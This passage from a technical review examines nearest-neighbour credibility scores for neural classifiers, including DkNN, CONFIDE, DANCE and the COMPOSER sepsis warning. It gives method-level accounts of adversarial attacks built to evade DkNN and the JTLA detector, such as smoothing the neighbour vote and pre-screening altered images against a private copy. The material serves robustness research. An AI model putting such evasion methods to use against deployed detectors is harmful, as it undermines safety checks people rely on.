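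The results on SNLI are more useful. Earlier studies had found that certain words in this data set predict the label because of how people wrote the sentences. Contradictions, for instance, often contain "nobody", "sleeping" or "no". Wallace and colleagues took 15 such words and ranked each by importance against the other words in its sentence, with 1 as the most important. Conformity ranked 14 of them higher than softmax did, and both methods ranked "nobody" first every time. The average rank of "no" was 2.5 with conformity and 5.7 with softmax. So the neighbours made the network's likely reliance on these words easier to see. However, the exact extent of that reliance is unknown, so a high rank for a suspicious word doesn't prove that the ranking is right.

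When Wallace and colleagues applied DkNN to text, turning conformity into a calibrated score, as Papernot and McDaniel do, did not improve the explanations. The nearest training sentences on SST and SNLI also did not make sense to people as explanations, unlike the basketball players that Papernot and McDaniel found for a photograph. Wallace and colleagues did not test whether conformity drops on unfamiliar kinds of text.

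### One layer of a transformer

Most text classifiers now use transformers. A transformer splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each layer computes a new vector for every token from the previous layer's vectors. BERT and RoBERTa are transformers pretrained on large amounts of unlabelled text. A user then fine-tunes such a network by training it further on labelled examples of one task.

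In *Uncertainty-Aware Transformers*, Vellore and Jha add conformal prediction to fine-tuned networks of this kind. Their method, CONFIDE, takes its ratio of neighbour distances from the earlier method CONFINE. CONFIDE usually represents a text by the vector of a special marker at its start, which BERT-style networks use as a summary. In RoBERTa-base this vector has 768 numbers. Joining the vectors of all tokens instead gives 393,216 numbers for a text of 512 tokens. This did slightly better in a comparison on two tasks, but with the largest network it ran out of graphics memory on long texts.

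For each candidate label, the program computes a ratio like that of Proedrou and colleagues, using the k nearest reference texts with that label and the k nearest with any other. The p-values include the correction for the new input, and the user can calibrate all classes together or each one separately. The reference texts are fine-tuning examples that the network classifies correctly. Excluding the rest removes some mislabelled texts, but it also removes difficult cases that could help a user recognise a similar new input as difficult. Vellore and Jha do not filter the calibration examples this way, because that would break exchangeability.

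They tested four networks, from BERT-tiny with about 4 million weights to RoBERTa-large with 355 million, on eight tasks from the GLUE benchmark and three from its harder successor, SuperGLUE. They compared CONFIDE with two conformal scores based on softmax probabilities and with a single nearest neighbour, but not with DkNN. The table gives some of the accuracies, in per cent:

| Task | BERT-tiny alone | With CONFIDE | RoBERTa-base alone | With CONFIDE |
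|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the sentence grammatical? (CoLA) | 58.6 | 69.0 | 84.1 | 84.9 |
| Is it a paraphrase? (MRPC) | 70.1 | 73.0 | 88.2 | 88.5 |
| Does it follow? (RTE) | 56.7 | 59.6 | 72.2 | 73.6 |
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 83.0 | 83.7 | 93.2 | 93.5 |

Always answering "grammatical" would match the accuracy reached with the ten-point gain on CoLA, because about 69 per cent of the sentences in its validation set are grammatical. Other gains rest on very few examples. CB has only 56 validation examples, so BERT-small's improvement from 62.5 to 71.4 per cent amounts to five more correct answers. Vellore and Jha also report the best settings from a search over layers and values of k, and picking the best of many can produce gains of a point or so by chance. On MultiRC, a reading task, RoBERTa-base's accuracy fell from 74.7 to 43.0 per cent with CONFIDE. Vellore and Jha do not explain this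 exception to their claim that accuracy holds up on the larger networks.

The prediction sets were often uninformative. On RTE, which has two labels, sets that contained the true label averaged 1.84 labels for RoBERTa-base and 1.99 for BERT-tiny, so nearly every BERT-tiny set included both labels.

The worst failures concern particular classes. BoolQ consists of yes-or-no questions about a passage, and BERT-tiny answered "true" to 906 of the 1,237 questions whose answer was "false". With all classes calibrated together, total coverage still looked close to its target. Mean credibility was 0.58 for the "false" questions and 0.65 for the "true" ones, and mean confidence was 0.87 and 0.89. These scores would have given a user almost no warning that about three quarters of the predictions on "false" questions were wrong. The network apparently represented both kinds of question in much the same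 way, so the wrong answers had close neighbours too.

Calibrating each class separately raised the coverage of "false" considerably but left it too low at strict error levels. On CB with RoBERTa-large, coverage of the "neutral" class stayed below 50 per cent at every error level, even with class-wise calibration. This appears to conflict with the formula for the p-value. A corrected p-value is never zero, so at a low enough error level every set contains every label and coverage is 100 per cent. Either the calculation differed from the formula or the plot omits the lowest error levels.

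Vellore and Jha blame failures of exchangeability, which they link to class imbalance and drift. Imbalance alone does not break exchangeability, and it cannot explain why coverage also fell below its target on CoLA as a whole. One possible cause is calibration on texts that had also been used for fine-tuning.

Choosing the layer was also difficult because results varied with the choice. The best results often came from layers before the last, and the best layer for RoBERTa-base on CoLA was in the eleventh of twelve blocks. Vellore and Jha suggest averaging the scores of adjacent layers as a remedy, but this would bring back some of the computation that DkNN requires.

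### How far down the list a label appears

*DANCE* (2026) uses CLIP, a network trained on images and their captions. Feng, Reich and colleagues leave CLIP unchanged and use its image encoder to represent each image. They then fit a small model to labelled images from the task to find which directions in the representation space matter most for the labels. The neighbour search gives those directions more weight.

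The first of two nonconformity scores is the position at which a label first appears in the list of neighbours. Calibration uses the scores of known examples to set a cutoff. Suppose the true label first appears at position 1 for 14 of 19 calibration images, and at positions 2, 3, 4, 7 and 20 for the other five. For an error level of 0.1, the cutoff is the 18th smallest of these positions, which is 7. The prediction set for a new image then contains every label found among its seven nearest neighbours. If those are five cats and two foxes, the set is {cat, fox}.

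The cutoff limits the size of every set, but the score cannot show that an image is unfamiliar. Because the nearest neighbour's label is always at position 1, and no calibration image can rank higher, that label's p-value is always 1, and credibility would be 1 whether the input was a cat, a letter or random noise.

The second score takes account of how the reference images cluster. It starts from the input's nearest neighbour, $a$, and compares it with each of the 50 nearest neighbours. With $d(a,i)$ for the distance between $a$ and neighbour $i$, a label's score is

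$$S(x,j)=\min_{i:\,y_i=j}\left(-\ln\frac{e^{-d(a,i)/\tau}}{\sum_m e^{-d(a,m)/\tau}}\right),$$

where $\tau$ is 0.01. Suppose there are only three neighbours: $a$ itself, which is a cat, another cat at distance 0.01 from $a$ and a fox at 0.02. Their weights are 1, 0.37 and 0.14, so "cat" scores 0.41 and "fox" 2.41. This score gives larger sets, because it tends to include all the classes in a cluster. It too ignores how far the input is from its neighbours. Moving an image away from all the reference images would leave both scores unchanged as long as its neighbours stayed the same.

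The final set contains the labels that pass both tests, and the permitted error is divided between the two. If one test is allowed an error of 3 per cent and the other 2 per cent, coverage is at least 95 per cent. Feng and colleagues choose the split with a search that favours small sets.

They tested the method on 11 image collections, including three versions of ImageNet and sets of satellite pictures, cars, food, pets and flowers. These are the averages for the transformer version of CLIP:

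| Method | Labels per set, target 90% | Coverage | Labels per set, target 95% | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DANCE | 2.49 | 93.0% | 4.96 | 96.3% |
| Position score only | 2.33 | 92.1% | 4.77 | 95.8% |
| Cluster score only | 5.82 | 93.6% | 8.20 | 96.5% |
| One-layer DkNN | 4.26 | 93.6% | 7.50 | 96.7% |
| Class probabilities of the fitted model (RAPS) | 2.21 | 90.4% | 5.29 | 95.2% |

At the 95 per cent target, DANCE's sets were about a third smaller than DkNN's. At 90 per cent, however, the fitted model's own probabilities gave slightly smaller sets than DANCE, and clearly smaller ones with the convolutional version of CLIP (3.12 labels against DANCE's 4.11).

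The comparison is slightly unfair to DkNN. The version in the table searches one layer, using the learned distances, and counts the labels of 75 neighbours. On ImageNet, the 20,000 reference images cover 1,000 classes, or about 20 images per class, so at least about 55 of an image's 75 neighbours must have a different label from its own. A smaller k might have shortened the sets, but Feng and colleagues kept the original value.

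They also measure the average gap between each class's coverage and the target. On ImageNet, with a 95 per cent target, DANCE's average gap was 6.5 percentage points. With about ten test images per class, even a method whose true coverage was exactly 95 per cent in every class would show a gap of about 6 points by chance, so small differences on this measure mean little.

### When the training data are out of reach

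DkNN looks for neighbours among the network's training examples. This is impossible for CLIP because OpenAI has not published its training images, and even if it had, their captions are not labels from a fixed list. DANCE takes its neighbours from a labelled collection for the new task, and CONFIDE takes them from the fine-tuning examples. CB has only about 250 fine-tuning examples, a tiny amount compared with the text RoBERTa was pretrained on.

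The score then measures support from the reference set, which may not cover everything the network learned. CLIP may have seen thousands of pictures of a fish that is missing from a user's 20,000 labelled photographs. A method that used distances to neighbours or disagreement among their labels could give the fish low credibility whether or not CLIP can recognise it. High credibility would show that labelled images with similar representations share the predicted label, but not that CLIP learned from similar images or learned the right thing from them.

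For many users, it is more useful to compare a prediction with examples they have labelled themselves. A museum sorting its own photographs can check each prediction against photographs its staff have labelled. It can also add a new species to the reference set and recalibrate, which changes the credibility scores without retraining the network. But two museums with different reference sets could get different scores for the same image and network, so a score can't be interpreted without a description of the reference set.

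When labelled examples are scarce, researchers also have a reason to use the same ones as neighbours and for calibration. DANCE does this in its main experiments, leaving each calibration image out of its own search. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that the strict guarantee then no longer applies. They repeated the ImageNet test with separate examples for each purpose and found the same coverage of 95.3 per cent, with 10.1 labels per prediction set instead of 10.8. The largest difference was on sketches at the 90 per cent target, where using separate examples raised coverage from 90.3 to 92.4 per cent and the number of labels from 6.4 to 8.1.

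If a network's training data are secret, they may include public benchmark images, and training examples make a poor calibration set. Private images collected after the network was trained are safer.

Users of many commercial language models cannot access the models' layers. Vellore and Jha suggest using either embeddings, which are lists of numbers that some providers export for a text, or scores based on the output alone. If the embeddings come from a different network than the answers, low credibility shows that the text is unlike the reference texts, but does not show how the answering network represents the text.

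### Malware, machines and language models

Malware changes constantly as its writers try to avoid detection, so a classifier trained on last year's programs has to classify new kinds every month. *Drift-Aware Explainable Prioritization for Windows PE Malware Forensic Triage* (2026) describes two systems, Transcend and Transcendent, that use conformal evaluation to withhold low-confidence predictions as malware changes. It also mentions a study that, without deploying Transcendent, tested it as a baseline on field data from EMBER2024, a collection of programs divided by date.

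Drift breaks exchangeability, so no theorem limits how often such a system will withhold predictions on ordinary new programs. A rise in withheld predictions can still be a useful sign that the classifier is out of date. Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro (2025), in *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks*, warn that a classifier's accuracy under drift is weak evidence of whether its confidence estimates stay reliable. When the estimates are poor, analysts review samples that do little to improve the classifier, and more wrong predictions are accepted. They propose checking the estimates separately from accuracy, and over time.

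The amount of computation needed for the neighbour search matters more in machines that must respond in real time, such as vehicles with learned components. *Assurance Monitoring of Learning Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems Using Inductive Conformal Prediction* (2021) trains a network specifically to produce useful distances. One version learns from triplets made up of an example, another of the same class and one of a different class. Training moves the first two closer together than the first and the third. The nonconformity scores then use Euclidean distances in the learned space. The paper reports that, in its experiments, this took less computation than conformal prediction without learned distances, with no loss of accuracy.

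Large language models pose a different problem because their false statements do not come from a fixed list of labels. *ICR Probe* (2025) divides methods for detecting false output from a model's hidden states into those that train a probe, a small classifier that reads the states, and those that calculate a measure from the states directly. Neither description includes a vote among labelled neighbours. A version of DkNN for this task would need a collection of answers that people had marked true or false, and its credibility would measure how well a new answer fits that collection. A false answer on a new subject could still lie among true ones if it differs from them only in a date or a name.

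### A sepsis warning in two emergency departments

The clearest case of deployment is in medicine. Sepsis is a dangerous reaction to infection that doctors need to treat early. Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”*, describe COMPOSER, a network that estimates every hour how likely a patient is to develop it. Before it gives an estimate, it compares the patient's representation with two "trust sets" of training examples, one with sepsis and one without. It uses similarity to all members of a set instead of the k nearest. The nonconformity score of example $i$ is

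$$\eta_i=-\sum_{j\neq i}\cos(h_i,h_j),$$

where $h_i$ is its representation and the sum covers the other members of the trust set and the new patient. If the patient's p-value is 0.05 or lower for both sets, the program returns "indeterminate" and makes no prediction.

The developers trained and tested the model on records of 515,720 patients from two hospital systems. In intensive care, it returned "indeterminate" for 25 to 28 per cent of the hours without sepsis and 12 to 14 per cent of those with it. These rates are far above 5 per cent because the trust sets are not a random sample. A search chose their members by how complete the records were and how well the network classified them, so the model can treat an ordinary patient with missing measurements as unusual. The threshold of 0.05 therefore does not limit false rejections to 5 per cent, even for patients from the same hospital.

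In the external hospital's intensive care units, COMPOSER raised 0.043 false alarms per patient-hour, compared with 0.296 for a simpler network. Shashikumar and colleagues attribute reductions of this size to the "indeterminate" label. But COMPOSER also handles old and missing measurements differently from the simpler network, so the comparison does not show how much the conformal step contributed.

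UC San Diego Health later began using COMPOSER in two emergency departments, where it sent alerts to nurses. Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, compared the 705 days before its introduction with the 145 days after, covering 6,217 patients with sepsis. In the later period, 9.5 per cent of patients with sepsis died in hospital. A statistical model based on the earlier period predicted 11.4 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval from 9.8 to 13.0. Each nurse received fewer than two alerts a month, and patients got antibiotics sooner when a nurse reported notifying a doctor immediately.

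The study was not randomised, and only one of the two hospitals had a significant fall in deaths. The study also did not compare COMPOSER with a version without the trust sets, and Boussina and colleagues did not study how alerts affected patients who turned out not to have sepsis. The fall in deaths is therefore evidence about the whole warning system, including the nurses' response, and does not show how many of the "indeterminate" results were right.

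## Tests against adversaries who know the method

Unlike COMPOSER's patients in San Diego, malware writers have a reason to deceive a classifier, and some will know how it works. DkNN's conformal guarantee does not cover inputs chosen by an attacker, and the published algorithm provides no certificate for altered images. Evidence that credibility can identify such inputs therefore has to come from attempts to evade it.

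### Attacks on the network alone

Papernot and McDaniel began with three attacks designed for ordinary networks: the fast gradient sign method (which changes the pixels in a single step), the basic iterative method and the Carlini–Wagner attack. On a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, the first two could change each pixel by up to 0.25 on MNIST and 0.05 on SVHN. The table gives the accuracy on the altered images, in per cent.

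| Data set and attack | Network alone | DkNN |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fast gradient sign | 27.1 | 54.9 |
| MNIST, basic iterative | 0.7 | 16.8 |
| MNIST, Carlini–Wagner | 0.7 | 94.4 |
| SVHN, fast gradient sign | 9.3 | 28.6 |
| SVHN, basic iterative | 4.7 | 17.9 |
| SVHN, Carlini–Wagner | 4.7 | 80.5 |

DkNN recovered most labels after the Carlini–Wagner attack but few after the basic iterative method, as it did on traffic signs. Papernot and McDaniel suspect that the basic iterative method gives images some real characteristics of the wrong class, which would also explain why these images often fool other networks.

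Most of DkNN's errors had low credibility. Credibility was below 0.5 for most altered traffic signs, whereas the softmax probability of the wrong label was often above 0.9 after the first two attacks. When credibility was high, DkNN had often recovered the true label. But many ordinary signs probably fall below 0.5 too, since their mean credibility was 0.46 in the 2022 tests. The comparison therefore does not show how many altered signs would pass a threshold that accepts most ordinary ones.

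None of these attacks took the neighbours into account, so they test DkNN on images meant to fool a different classifier. Such images are much easier to handle than ones made to fool DkNN itself.

### Imitating one guide image

Papernot and McDaniel also tested the adaptive attack that alters an image so that its first-layer representation resembles that of a guide image, the closest image from another class. They assumed that the attacker knows the training set. The attack succeeded on 19.6 per cent of MNIST images with pixel changes of up to 0.3, and on 70.0 per cent of SVHN images with changes of up to 0.1.

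They nevertheless describe DkNN as robust to this attack, because the successful images no longer clearly showed the original digit. Classifying an altered 3 as an 8 is hardly a mistake if it really looks like an 8. They printed SVHN examples in test-set order and judged them all either ambiguous or recognisable as the wrong digit.

This led them to question the usual definition of robustness, which requires the same label for every image within a fixed distance of the original. Some images within that distance may look like a different digit to a person. They point out that this problem does not arise with malware, because an analyst can run the altered program in a virtual machine and see what it does.

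The low success rate on MNIST could also mean that the attack was weak. This was plausible because informed attackers had already beaten several other detectors that inspect hidden representations.

### Winning the vote

In *On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors*, Sitawarin and Wagner (2019) tested DkNN with a stronger attack. They rebuilt DkNN for MNIST with the original network design and $k=75$, and assumed the attacker knows everything about it, including the calibration set.

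Matching a guide image is harder than necessary, because DkNN does not require the altered image to resemble any particular training image. DkNN counts 300 votes, 75 from each of four layers, and the attacker only needs enough of them to go to a wrong class. Each neighbour's vote counts the same, whether the neighbour is very close or barely among the nearest 75. Sitawarin and Wagner therefore looked for changes that would bring many training images of the wrong class just close enough to vote.

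DkNN is difficult to attack because its votes change in jumps. A tiny change to a pixel usually leaves every neighbour in place, so an attacker can't tell from it which way to alter the image. The attack replaced the count with a smooth approximation, which does respond to tiny changes, and the resulting images were then checked against the real DkNN.

The table compares the two attacks on MNIST. The size is the Euclidean distance between the original and altered images, and the last two columns are averages over successful attacks.

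| Attack and limit | DkNN accuracy | Size of change | Credibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guide image, pixel change up to 0.2 | 88.9% | 2.66 | 0.08 |
| Votes, pixel change up to 0.2 | 17.4% | 3.48 | 0.10 |
| Guide image, size about 3.5 | 50.0% | 3.44 | 0.14 |
| Votes, size about 3.5 | 0.6% | 3.38 | 0.38 |

Without an attack, accuracy was 98.83 per cent and mean credibility was 0.66. A perturbation of size 3.48 is equivalent to turning 12 of the 784 pixels from black to white, or to changing about 300 pixels by 0.2 each. When the attacker could change each pixel by up to 0.3, accuracy fell to zero.

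The vote-based attack was much more successful under both kinds of limit, so DkNN had resisted the guide-image attack mostly because that attack was weak. Sitawarin and Wagner did not include SVHN or GTSRB in this test. They chose MNIST because earlier research suggested that other tasks are even easier to attack.

In one example, DkNN classified a 6 as a 5 after the attack. Most of its nearest neighbours at the first layer were still 6s, but almost all of those at the last layer were 5s. A user checking each layer separately could have noticed this change, but an attacker who expected such a check could put more effort into the first layer.

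### A credibility threshold of 0.1

An operator might accept an occasional wrong label if DkNN gave it low credibility. Sitawarin and Wagner examined a rule that rejects every prediction with credibility below 0.1. If rejections count as errors, the rule lowers accuracy on ordinary digits from 98.83 to 91.15 per cent.

They consider the drop of 7.7 points a large loss for such a simple task. The drop consists of correct predictions that the rule rejected. Even if the rule also rejected all of the 1.2 per cent that were wrong, it would have rejected only 8.9 per cent of ordinary images, close to the false alarm bound of about 10 per cent for a threshold of 0.1. An operator who thinks this rejects too many ordinary images can choose a lower threshold, but more altered images will then pass.

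Sitawarin and Wagner expect a credibility threshold to reject more ordinary images on SVHN and GTSRB, where more of those images have low credibility. The 2022 tests support this for traffic signs, where even a threshold of 0.04 rejected more ordinary images than the bound allows.

The rule caught most of the altered images that were mislabelled, but it accepted 28 per cent of them at a maximum pixel change of 0.2 and 43 per cent at 0.3. The attack caused about 83 per cent of all images to be mislabelled at 0.2, so roughly 23 per cent of all images received a wrong label that the rule accepted. At 0.3 every image was mislabelled, so the share of all images was also 43 per cent.

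These shares understate the danger from a patient attacker. Someone who knows the whole system can run a private copy of it, discard every altered image with low credibility, and submit only those that pass. If the attacker has ten original images, each with a 23 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one works is about 93 per cent, assuming that the outcomes are independent and that any wrong label will do.

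The attack was also designed to find small changes that alter the label, not to raise credibility. Sitawarin and Wagner say that simple adjustments might produce higher scores. In the last row of the earlier table, a different limit on the change raised mean credibility to 0.38 at about the same Euclidean size, which supports this. The figures of 28 and 43 per cent are therefore closer to a minimum than to an estimate of what an informed attacker could achieve.

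Sitawarin and Wagner still consider credibility more robust than the softmax probability for detecting adversarial examples. The threshold flags about 72 per cent of images altered with a pixel change of 0.2, and at most 9 per cent of ordinary images. That could be useful against an attacker who can't check the scores in advance.

### Smaller changes and higher scores

Sitawarin and Wagner (2020), in *Minimum-Norm Adversarial Examples on KNN and KNN-Based Models*, improved their attack and found that it needed even smaller changes. One weakness of the earlier version was that it selected the relevant training images only at the start, although an image's neighbours change as the attack alters it. The new version updated this selection regularly and made several attempts from different starting points.

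They measured the average Euclidean change needed to alter the label of 100 MNIST digits. For the networks alone they used the Carlini–Wagner attack.

| Classifier | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 1.40 | 2.83 |
| DkNN | 1.75 | 2.46 |
| Neighbours at one layer | 1.52 | 2.30 |
| Neighbours in compressed features of three layers | 1.26 | 2.40 |

DkNN increased the change needed to fool the network by about a quarter, while adversarial training doubled it. Sitawarin and Wagner conclude that adversarial training beats all the neighbour-based defences they tested. Adversarial training lowered the network's accuracy on ordinary digits from 98.8 to 96.5 per cent, whereas DkNN on the ordinary network kept it at 98.8 per cent. Adding DkNN to the adversarially trained network raised accuracy to 97.7 per cent but made it less resistant to attack than the network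 alone.

Each figure is only an upper limit on the smallest change that would work, so a better attack on one of the defences could change their order. For DkNN, the average change needed had already fallen from 1.99 with the old attack to 1.75 with the improved one.

Credibility was harder to fool in this study than the label. The smallest changes that altered the label produced images with very low credibility, so Sitawarin and Wagner also searched for images whose neighbours nearly all belonged to the same wrong class. When at least about 98 per cent of the neighbours belonged to it, credibility was 0.275 or higher and the average change was 3.39. When all of them did, credibility was 1 and the average change was 4.03, more than twice the 1.75 needed to change the label alone.

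This difference follows from how DkNN calculates its scores. A label can win with fewer than half of the 300 votes, but on an easy task like MNIST, the neighbours of ordinary images have such uniform labels that six votes for other labels lower credibility to about 0.275. An attacker who needs high credibility must also make the first-layer neighbours match the wrong label, and that layer's representation is the closest to the pixels.

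The larger changes were clearly visible and gave the digits features of the wrong class. Sitawarin and Wagner therefore call credibility a potentially good way to filter out such attacks on MNIST, though they add that a better attack may prove them wrong. Their result covers attacks of limited Euclidean size, so it does not overturn the 2019 finding that many images with small changes to each pixel passed a threshold of 0.1.

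### An attack on JTLA

JTLA, the detector that compares the neighbours' labels with their usual shares, has a special score for adversarial images. An altered image should look unusual for the class the network predicts, but fairly normal for the class it came from. If $q_c$ is the combined p-value for class $c$ and $\hat c$ is the predicted class, the score is

$$\ln\frac{\max_{c\neq\hat c} q_c}{q_{\hat c}}.$$

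Suppose a network classifies an altered 3 as an 8. If the image has a p-value of 0.01 as an 8 and 0.4 as a 3, the score is ln(0.4/0.01), or about 3.7. An ordinary 8 might have a p-value of 0.5 as an 8 and at most 0.01 as any other digit, which gives a score of about −3.9 or lower. An ordinary image that the network misclassifies may look fairly normal for both classes, in which case its score will be near 0.

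*A General Framework For Detecting Anomalous Inputs to DNN Classifiers* tests this score against a defence-aware attack. The attacker knows the network fully but the detector only partly, and may not know the detector's threshold or which layers it uses. The attack tries to increase the number of neighbours from the wrong class relative to the number from the original class, summed over all layers, while keeping the change to the input small. It uses a smooth version of the count for the same reason as Sitawarin and Wagner's attack.

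DkNN did well in some tests and failed in others. JTLA detected adversarial images better than DkNN and four other methods in almost every test. An exception was the defence-aware attack on SVHN, where Odds, a method that checks how the network's class scores change under random noise, had higher average precision. When Raghuram and colleagues looked only at false alarm rates below 20 per cent, JTLA was ahead again for small changes to the images.

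This is a harder test than the standard attacks, but it probably overstates JTLA's resistance. The attack is designed to change the total count of neighbours, which DkNN uses to predict a label. JTLA's score depends on how the labels at each layer differ from the usual pattern, and the attack is not designed to lower that score directly. An attacker could change DkNN's prediction and still leave an unusual pattern that JTLA can detect. The comparison with Odds is biased the other way, because Odds does not use neighbours and the attack was not designed to evade it.

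### Whether successful attacks change the meaning

p-DkNN's defence against attackers rests on the same argument as Papernot and McDaniel's. Dziedzic and colleagues report some robustness to adaptive attacks, and say that images which get past p-DkNN are "more likely" to contain meaningful changes. In their view, this defeats the purpose of the attack. Their abstract makes a stronger claim, that the method forces attackers to introduce such changes. A higher likelihood does not imply that every successful attack has to do so.

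A plausible reason for the weaker claim is that an altered 4 has to resemble real 9s in the network's representations to get past p-DkNN's distance checks. If those representations depend on the same features that people use, the image will also look more like a 9 to a person.

The adaptive attack that Dziedzic and colleagues give as an example imitates a guide image. Attacks of this kind were much weaker against DkNN than the attack based on votes. Steering an image towards one particular image of another class may in itself produce visible traces of that class.

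In 2019, Sitawarin and Wagner attacked DkNN with changes that altered the meaning of some images but not others. When they limited the Euclidean size of the change, the attack often made the digit look more like a different one. Most of these alterations were subtle, but some 4s had their tops closed like a 9, and one 3 looked close to an 8. In another case, the attack weakened the stroke that distinguishes a 6 from a 5. When they instead limited the change to each pixel, the attack usually spread faint changes over the whole image, and a person would still see the original digit.

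Those faint changes reduced accuracy to 17.4 per cent, so an attacker does not have to redraw the digit to change DkNN's label. The 2020 results better fit the narrower claim that an attacker has to redraw the digit to get high credibility. But 28 per cent of the successful images with faint changes passed the threshold of 0.1, and Sitawarin and Wagner do not say whether those were the ones that looked different.

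Researchers made all these judgements by looking at the images themselves. Neither Papernot and McDaniel nor Sitawarin and Wagner report a test in which other people labelled the altered digits, so it is unclear how many really looked like a different digit. Such a test would be easy to run, and would show whether most people still read an altered 4 as a 4, in which case the attack has worked, or read it as a 9, which would make the method's answer reasonable.

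A visible change to an image can defeat an attack if a person will look at the image and become suspicious. But if a program sorts millions of uploads that nobody sees, an ambiguous digit or a visibly altered picture may serve the attacker just as well as an image with no visible change.

### Neighbours among more robust features

DkNN takes its representations from an ordinary network, so one possible remedy is to search for neighbours in representations that small changes to the input cannot move as far. Sitawarin and Wagner tried this in *Defending Against Adversarial Examples with K-Nearest Neighbor*, using the 75 nearest neighbours at a single layer. They took some representations from adversarially trained networks and others from networks trained without labels, such as an autoencoder, which compresses an image and then reconstructs it. They expected an autoencoder to keep more information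 about the image than a classifier does, which might make its representations harder to disturb.

The table gives accuracy on ordinary images and, in brackets, the average Euclidean change needed to alter the label.

| Data set and training | Network alone | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 98.8% (1.47) | 98.7% (2.11) |
| MNIST, adversarial | 94.7% (2.91) | 97.3% (3.04) |
| MNIST, autoencoder | none | 95.1% (3.07) |
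| MNIST, raw pixels | none | 94.6% (3.14) |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 93.0% (0.21) | 93.0% (0.14) |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 80.5% (1.24) | 79.5% (2.30) |

On CIFAR-10, classifying by nearest neighbours made the ordinary network slightly easier to fool, but nearly doubled the change to an image needed to fool the adversarially trained one. The autoencoder was about as hard to fool as a nearest-neighbour search on raw pixels, and not much more accurate. Most representations learned without labels gave too low an accuracy on CIFAR-10 to be worth testing further.

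A network trained to separate its classes into tight clusters was the most accurate on MNIST, at 99.4 per cent with nearest-neighbour classification, but a change of only 1.71 to an image was enough to make it misclassify. This fits Frosst and colleagues' argument against tight clusters.

To explain the differences, Sitawarin and Wagner measured how far a tiny change to the pixels can move each representation. In the ordinary network, the representation could move about 26 times as far as the pixels did. The factor was only 1.8 after adversarial training and 1.5 for the autoencoder. These factors are consistent with the differences, but they also depend on the scale of the representations, so multiplying all the representations by ten would raise the factor tenfold without changing any neighbours. Another network that learned without labels had a factor of only 2.1 and was no harder to fool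 than the ordinary network.

The stronger attack of 2020 weakens the case for this defence. When the defence used neighbours at one layer of an adversarially trained MNIST network, the new attack lowered the average change needed to fool it from 2.93 to 2.30. This was clearly worse than the 2.83 for such a network alone, whereas neighbours had shown a small advantage in 2019. The later study also used five neighbours instead of 75 and trained its networks differently, so the attack was not the only difference. Sitawarin and Wagner did not repeat the tests on CIFAR-10 or with the autoencoder, so the larger gains there have been tested only against the weaker attack.

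Some defences can guarantee that no change below a certain size will alter the label, however skilled the attacker. In *Defending Against Adversarial Examples with K-Nearest Neighbor*, Sitawarin and Wagner also trained an autoencoder whose encoder never moves two images further apart than they were as pixels, and used only the single nearest neighbour. If the nearest example of a 3 is at distance 2 from an image and the nearest example of any other digit is at distance 4, no change smaller than 1 can alter the label. At the encoder's first layer, this guaranteed the correct label for 80 per cent of MNIST digits against any change smaller than 0.5, and for 36 per cent against any change smaller than 1. The guarantee covered changes up to 0.86 on average, and their attack needed changes averaging 1.82, so the average smallest change that alters the label lies between the two. These tests measured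 only whether the label changed, not credibility.
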